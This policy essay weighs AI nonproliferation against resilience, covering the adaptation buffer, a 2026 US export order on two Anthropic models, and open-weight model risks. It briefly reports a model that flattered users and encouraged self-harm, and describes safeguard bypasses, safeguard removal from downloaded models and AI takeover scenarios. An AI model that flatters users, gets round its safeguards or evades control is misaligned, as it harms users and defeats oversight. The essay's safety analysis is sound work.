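Some opponents of nonproliferation conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Toner objects that this does nothing about the danger. She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, the buffer is now around four to seven months by the UK AI Security Institute's measurements.

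Bernardi and colleagues group such preparations by whether they discourage the harmful use, stop it from succeeding or limit the damage afterwards. Toner's suggestions and one of theirs fit this scheme as follows.

| Aim | Cyberattacks on vital services | Engineered viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage or obstruct the attempt | International agreements on bringing attackers to justice | Screening of orders for DNA and other key materials |
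| Make the attempt fail | Defensive software built with the best models, and help for utilities to rework their security | Stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many strains |
| Limit the damage | Plans for responding and recovering across the whole economy | Better disease monitoring, and factories that can quickly make more vaccine |

Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers her list only as a sketch. Many of the measures do not use AI, and most would also be useful against attackers who don't use it.

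Companies can lengthen a buffer by keeping frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an equivalent, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by recognising a dangerous capability sooner, so that the buffer starts earlier. Some AI companies run uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. In 2025, after OpenAI said that one of its systems was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

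She therefore accepts some nonproliferation, but expects it only to delay the spread while society builds its defences. Hendrycks and his co-authors want restrictions that last. The difference affects how much a leak matters. If the defences will be ready in a year, a model that leaks after ten months leaves society exposed for two months, whereas without defences the exposure has no obvious end.

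In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, and limited it to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. This gave defenders a head start, meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, found 23,019 flaws, including 1,587 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530, and by 22 May the maintainers had fixed 75. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design repairs fast enough. Six weeks is a short time to judge the programme, and later counts should be higher. But the early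 results suggest that a better model does not help defenders much if they lack the people to act on what it finds.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) similarly argue that governments should decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. A hospital or water company may have too few security staff to use a frontier model even if access is free. One American programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment, partly by testing them on a digital copy of a hospital.

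Ee and Kraprayoon cite China's response to Covid-19 as a warning. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were less potent than some Western ones and too few elderly people took them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed. They also acknowledge that holding back a model delays useful products, makes a company's claims about the model harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

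### Arguing from misuse while fearing takeover

Toner thinks that some advocates of nonproliferation give the public the wrong reason for it. They talk about terrorists and imply that the restrictions must last indefinitely. When she questions them, she often finds that they worry at least as much about AI takeover, in which an AI seizes control from people. They also expect AI to improve so fast that the restrictions would matter only for a short time. They have modest measures in mind, such as delaying the open release of new capabilities by a year or two or preventing China from stealing American models.

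This proposal shifts from the problem of controlling a single system to that of halting the spread of a technology. An advocate who worries that a company cannot control its own AI has a reason to restrict that company, but he publicly concludes that governments should keep existing capabilities from everyone else. If the model is already dangerous in its developer's hands, keeping it from terrorists does nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

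The two dangers also call for different policies. Takeover is mainly a risk from the most capable systems, so a policy against it can focus on the frontier, where few developers need watching. Export controls on chips suit such a policy because training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of chips. Toner is pessimistic about firmware features as a defence against terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI. Restrictions aimed at takeover could end once developers know how to control the most capable systems, while restrictions aimed at misuse would have to last until society could withstand the resulting attacks.

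Toner suspects that advocates emphasise hackers and bioterrorists because AI takeover sounds "wacky". This can backfire because listeners hear a demand for permanent and increasingly invasive surveillance, which most of these advocates do not want. Her evidence comes from her own conversations, so it can't show how common the habit is. She does not accuse Hendrycks and his co-authors of it, since they say explicitly that their plan is about misuse. An advocate who mostly fears takeover may still be right about bioweapons, but he needs to show that his proposed restrictions would work against them.

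### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to relying on safeguards within models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an answer is safe usually depends on context the model lacks.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only say that a project is due and ask the recipient to open a document. The harm is in the document, which the criminal never shows to the model. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. Someone spreading disinformation can likewise ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context himself.

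This problem arises even when a model follows its rules perfectly. The criminal in the example does not need to jailbreak the model, which would mean tricking it into breaking those rules. Stricter rules will also block many honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be where the attack happens. Against phishing, these include email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

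They allow some exceptions. A model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, for instance, because those are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think it is worth trying to misuse a model before its release, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They note that a company running a model on its own computers can review everything an account has asked over time, which reveals much more than a single request.

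Their argument is most convincing when each request looks innocent, such as a request for help with an email, and less convincing for specialised questions. Few people have an honest reason to ask how to make a particular virus spread more easily, so refusing to answer affects few legitimate users and may stop a novice who cannot work out the answer alone. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor played down this kind of help because information about pathogens was already on the internet. OpenAI's later warning about novices weakens that reply, since a model that can explain a procedure and correct mistakes is more useful than a list of documents. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that a bioterrorist has to obtain materials, grow the organism and release it. These steps are still necessary, and they give defenders other places to intervene.

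*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives another reason not to focus only on the model. An attacker might combine an ordinary model with sensitive biological data that the model's developer never gave it. Tests of the model alone would miss this danger, but a company that screens DNA orders might catch the attacker.

### One chokepoint or many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that criminals can ignore licensing rules. In their 2026 essay for the same institute, they add that a serious attempt at nonproliferation would restrict downloadable models and even customers' access to models that stay on a company's computers. They doubt that the demands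 for more government power would stop there.

They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection fails all at once, and the damage is greater if society has neglected its other defences. Restricting AI to a few suppliers also makes many products rely on the same model, so one flaw can expose them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

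Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that their plan has three measures, not one, but all three are meant to stop an attacker from getting a dangerous capability, and none protects anyone after he has it. Resilience can also depend on chokepoints. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders better, for example. A society is less brittle when an attacker has to get through several different kinds of chokepoints, and restrictions on AI can be one of them.

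Their 2025 essay also counts some safeguards as nonproliferation, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, because these leave decisions with the developer and not the user. This blurs the useful distinction between controlling a single system and halting the spread of a technology. A company can remove such knowledge from its own model without a licensing system or surveillance of anyone else, so the practical objections to policing the whole world don't apply, although honest researchers may lose a useful tool.

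Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is hard to put into practice. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the American government's record underwhelming. Restricting a few companies is easier, because a president can do it alone. Bengio and colleagues found that efforts to build resilience to AI were still "uneven and largely untested". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting models may draw money and attention away from better cyber defences. That risk seems real if officials treat the restriction as the solution, but smaller if they announce from the start when it will end and what defenders must do by then.

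For cyberattacks, the debate may already be partly settled. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this warning as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning people, and he agrees.

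### When defence may be too hard

An adaptation buffer is useful only if society can use the time to build defences. Software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it. For a virus that spreads before anyone has symptoms and kills most of the people it infects, there may be no adequate defence for many years. If preparations take five years and the capability spreads after one, society is exposed for four. Hospitals and vaccine factories will also reduce the harm much less in a pandemic that kills their staff than in a bad but less deadly one.

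The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that ten groups a year try to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is about 65%. Better defences that cut each group's chance to 1% would lower this to about 10%. But if AI also made such attempts so easy that a hundred groups tried, the chance would rise back to about 63%, cancelling almost all the benefit of the better defences.

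The possibility that nobody can defend against the most dangerous AI capabilities is the best reason to keep trying to restrict them, even if the restrictions have serious drawbacks. But it is not evidence that the restrictions will last, because the cost of training falls for these capabilities just as it does for any other. If neither defence nor nonproliferation works, governments can still try to control what an attacker needs besides AI, such as DNA and laboratory equipment, or try to prevent developers from creating the capabilities at all.

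Toner acknowledges two ways her proposal could fail. If AI improves very quickly, society might face several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between great powers. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would leave no buffer, because everyone who had downloaded such a model could use the technique immediately.

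Toner's argument also leaves out AI takeover. People have long adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work there. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) offers a partial answer. Many takeover scenarios involve an engineered virus or some other dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and harmful uses. If governments monitor the equipment for making such things, it will be harder for both terrorists and a rogue AI to get. This helps only with methods that people have foreseen, and the paper treats an AI that manipulates people as a much more uncertain danger.

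Some measures against misuse could make an AI takeover more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to promote competition among developers, including through the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

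## The United States export order on two Anthropic models

Anthropic could withdraw its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because nobody could download them. On 12 June 2026 the United States government told the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national used either model. The government was using export controls, a tool for stopping a technology from spreading, largely to respond to a defect in one product. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, once Anthropic had repaired the defect.

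### A head start for defenders

Anthropic had restricted its strongest model before any official ordered it to. In April, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, which at first included Apple, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*. By June, about 200 firms had access, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

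Glasswing's members did not receive the model's weights, so the project was a form of system-level control. Each new member strengthens the defence but also gives outsiders another possible route to the model. If each of 200 members had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18%.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members. To prevent misuse, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on safeguards for Fable and much more on its choice of customers for Mythos.

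### The letter of 12 June

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately.

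Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first having to publish a rule for the whole industry. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used the power in the 2018 law before, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

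The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those in San Francisco, because of a rule about "deemed exports". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule makes sense for technical knowledge because an engineer who learns how to build a missile guidance system can take that knowledge home without shipping anything. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so an Indian engineer on a temporary visa would need a licence but a colleague with a green card would not.

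It is much less clear that using an AI model releases any technology in this sense. Staff who build a model may see its source code or weights, but a customer sees only its answers. According to University of Pittsburgh guidance, foreign nationals in the United States may operate controlled equipment without a licence, although they may need one to receive the technology behind it. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond the law.

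### The government's security case

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models. One official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had dismissed the reported bypass as minor and refused to fix it.

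Besides Fable's safeguards, officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used the model. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic asked the government to approve 111 organisations for early access, then added 50 more without promptly telling it. Officials checking the additions reportedly found a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. South Korea's three main operators denied any involvement, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access during their talks about the order.

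These suspicions came from anonymous officials, but the underlying concern was reasonable. A hostile government with access to Mythos could use it to find flaws in American software. It could also train its own model on Mythos's answers, a technique called distillation. That would spread the technology even if Anthropic kept control of the model's weights.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the bypass finding was narrow, that other public models could do the same work, and that no tester had found a way to defeat the safeguards across a wide range of cyber tasks. It argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody can yet make a model that resists every bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but more than 80 cybersecurity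 executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says that the abilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", and he kept the right to change the list at any time, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Anthropic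 made the model available again worldwide the next day.

By then the company had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The lack of detail matters because, if 1% of attempts worked, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure covers only this technique and doesn't measure how well Fable resists others. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

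The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that applied to the old safeguards too, the test supports Anthropic's initial decision to release Fable more than it explains why the government had to stop it.

Lutnick's final letter also rested on promises. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The company separately listed what it would offer:

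- early access for government testers to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them
- quick notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

### What the order kept from spreading

The order did not stop anyone from acquiring the technology, because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. It also did not make the reported ability scarce. Anthropic tested several other models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have switched to either model by the next day.

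Without the order, someone might have found a broader bypass during those 18 days that exposed the full abilities of Mythos, or collected enough answers to train a rival model. Officials did not have to prove that either was happening to justify a short precaution. But such a precaution delays these harms only while comparable models remain out of reach, and Anthropic has competitors that the order did not bind.

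The terms of the order were also a poor match for the defect. A way around a safeguard works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, it could have complied by excluding foreigners and left the flawed safeguard in place for every American. The order became a product recall only because the company could not tell which customers were foreign. The flaw in Fable justified a ban on foreign users only if foreigners were the main danger and had no other way to get the same help.

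That premise is more plausible for Mythos 5. Its safety depended more on who the customers were, so a government that suspected one of them had good reason to check the customer list. This may be why Mythos was restored first, to named organisations, while Fable had to wait for a repair. Even so, approving customers is system-level control, not nonproliferation. Andrew Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, draws a similar distinction between access to a capability and possession of a technology. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he doubts that laws written to control things can effectively govern capabilities.

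Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, noticed another inconsistency. The bureau that stopped Fable and Mythos was allowing companies to sell high-end AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Those chips can help a Chinese developer train its own model, so selling them does more to spread the technology than giving a customer an account does.

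### Leverage over the companies

The order was more effective at putting pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would worry about a company whose main product the government could turn off. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises. OpenAI had a reason to cooperate too. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that there were about 20 partners, with no public list and no way to apply.

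The government already had some of what the order secured. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The order added firmer promises and a credible threat. It also made approval less valuable, because a developer that passes the government's tests now knows that officials may change their minds three days later.

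Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release and explicitly avoided mandatory licences. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with the same rules for every frontier developer. It has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The June bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first measure.

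A scale written by the companies it would restrain needs independent review. Legislation also takes time, which officials facing a serious flaw may not have. A statute could let the government suspend a model for a few days in an emergency, after which it would have to publish its reasons or lift the suspension.

The order may have weakened the American influence abroad that it was meant to protect. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Foreign buyers of encryption reacted similarly to American controls in the 1990s.

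### Who chooses the trusted users

The Stimson Center warns that limiting access to powerful models concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies. A company that decides who may use its best model also decides who benefits first and what everyone else may ask. When Fable launched, for example, Anthropic sent requests that looked like distillation attempts to a weaker model without telling users. It apologised and made the practice visible on 11 June, after AI researchers objected.

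Another danger of government control is that officials can use a safety measure to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the order. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Outsiders have little way to determine the motive without published criteria.

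The Stimson Center supports its case for resilience by noting that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the models had to stay restricted while the government strengthened its defences. But the Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first Mythos model.

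Its warning is more convincing about how companies and officials choose users than about whether they should ever restrict access. Opening Mythos to everyone in April would have spread power more widely, but attackers would have received the model on the same day as the people repairing the flaws. A company or government can preserve the defenders' head start and still reduce the concentration of power by publishing its criteria, letting any hospital or foreign utility apply, giving reasons for refusals and setting an end date for the restriction.

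## AI models anyone can download

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every copy was on computers it controlled. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, gave up the ability to do the same with its model GLM-5.3 when it published the model's weights in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build a complete cyberattack tool without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. Anthropic employees wrote the paper, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the Commerce Department's testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, but about four months later anyone with enough hardware could run a similar model.

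### What a developer gives up

Once other people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer watch for abuse, close accounts, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

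The developer of an open model can still publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it. It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. A developer also can't easily track what happens to its model, because people alter it, combine it with other software and republish it under new names. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of these versions were made specifically to disable safeguards.

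A model's size limits who can run it after downloading it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,500 gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card holds about 32. Most users will therefore rent such a model from a hosting company, which can refuse customers and watch for abuse much as a developer can. This limit is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

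### The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have the means for a "full shutdown" in place before training began. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. The final version defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them.

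The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had objected that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might delete it. The final wording addressed this concern by excluding copies on other people's computers from the duty. A company could therefore publish a model's weights, turn off its own servers and comply fully while thousands of copies kept running. A law cannot sensibly require the impossible, but this duty did not ensure that anyone could stop a model after its release.

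A clause separate from the shutdown switch requirement did affect open models. Before releasing a model, its developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. Derivatives included exact copies and versions that someone else had altered with a limited amount of computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

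### How far behind the best open models are

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from two to ten months. Much of the difference comes from what each researcher tested and when they stopped collecting data.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the general gap between open and closed models with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. He took the best open model's score and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

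In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe those closed models as "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Barry counted back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the gap at release would have been closer to four or five months.

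The UK AI Security Institute compared release dates instead, in tests it published in July. It gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking ciphers, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 did as well on these tasks as closed models released four months before it. The institute also had models attack simulated company networks. The main attack requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a model released almost seven months before it. The institute gives the seven-month figure less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

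| Source | What the models did | Gap | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General tests | 3 months (2 at release) | 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General tests | 4 months | Average since January 2026 |
| Barry | Cyber tests | 6–7 months | Apparently October 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | The open model's release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months | The open model's release |

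The cyber estimates largely agree when measured from the same starting point. The general gap still looks shorter. This may reflect a real difference between skills, since a developer can match a rival at ordinary programming before matching it at long cyberattacks.

It may also reflect the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. But the UK institute thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its set-up to get their best results.

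All these figures describe models that outsiders could test, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The adaptation buffer is what matters to defenders, however, and it appears to have been about four months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3. In July the UK institute had warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and GLM-5.3 repeated it within weeks.

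### Safeguards meant to survive release

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off the filters placed around it and undo much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Some developers barely try to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

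A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, removing text related to biological weapons from the training data for some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous subject and performed as well as the others on other subjects.

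The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. That was more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool.

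Other results are mixed. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about these weapons by about a third, which is useful but leaves most of the advantage in place. Casper and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI's Eric Wallace and others in which the filtering used for gpt-oss proved ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science. It does little to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language, and nobody knows how well it could separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where both use the same knowledge.

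Developers can also train a model so that dangerous knowledge is easier to remove later. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues steered such knowledge into a particular set of a model's parameters, then deleted those parameters. They used a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology standing in for the dangerous subject. Restoring the knowledge took an attacker seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard removal method.

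These are small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as O'Brien's. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filters. They also expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can hope only to make undoing it too burdensome.

How much protection a model's resistance to alteration gives depends on who has to pay to overcome it. If restoring knowledge removed from the model costs $1 million, almost no amateur can afford it, but one wealthy group could do it and publish the altered copy for every amateur to download. For attackers, breaking a safeguard is a best-shot good, meaning that the single most successful attempt can benefit all of them. Resistance to alteration therefore delays misuse more reliably than it prevents it.

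### Passing a test before release

Suppose a company tells a minister that its new open-weight model passed every safety test, so businesses can safely build on it. The tests are evidence only about the weights as released, but the minister concludes that every version anyone ever makes from those weights will be safe too.

Some versions will become less safe by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which people unintentionally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own work, and standard tests often missed the change. If developers make 5,000 versions of a model and each has a 0.1% chance of losing an important safeguard unnoticed, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. People will deliberately make other versions less safe, and the number of accidents can't be used to estimate how many.

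For its tests to support its conclusion, the company needs evidence of what the model can do after determined people have altered it. OpenAI gathered some before it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. Even these copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This is much better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, because it shows what the model can do without its safeguards. But the result depends on the testers' skill and the methods of 2025, while the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

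The fact that people can remove a model's safeguards makes its release dangerous only if the model has a harmful ability that attackers could not already get elsewhere. Showing that the safeguards can be removed is therefore not enough to show that the release is dangerous.

### What open models are good for

Researchers outside the big companies need a model's weights to study how it works internally and to test what happens when someone alters it. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier. R1 also showed the reasoning it wrote before answering, which OpenAI largely hid in its rival model. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that this reasoning could be more harmful than the final answer, a problem that checking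 only the answers would miss. A team at the UK AI Security Institute relies partly on access to weights for its work on model transparency.

These studies can improve control over many systems, including closed ones, but the weights that make them possible are available to everyone. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes before it sends them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes and had it work out the flaws behind them. For about $1,000 in computing per release, it built attacks on six versions of Firefox that could steal files from anyone who visited a prepared website. The experiment showed defenders that they must shorten the delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users. Criminals could use the model the same way, because running it doesn't require permission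 from Zhipu, its developer.

If publishing a model raised the number of holders from 5 to 500, and all of them were equally risky, research would have to cut the risk per holder to a hundredth of its previous level just to keep the total risk the same. In practice the required reduction is smaller, because most people who download a model are harmless. But many safety studies do not need the newest model, or need only a few laboratories to have it. Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to outside researchers before the public, could provide part of the benefit with much less spread.

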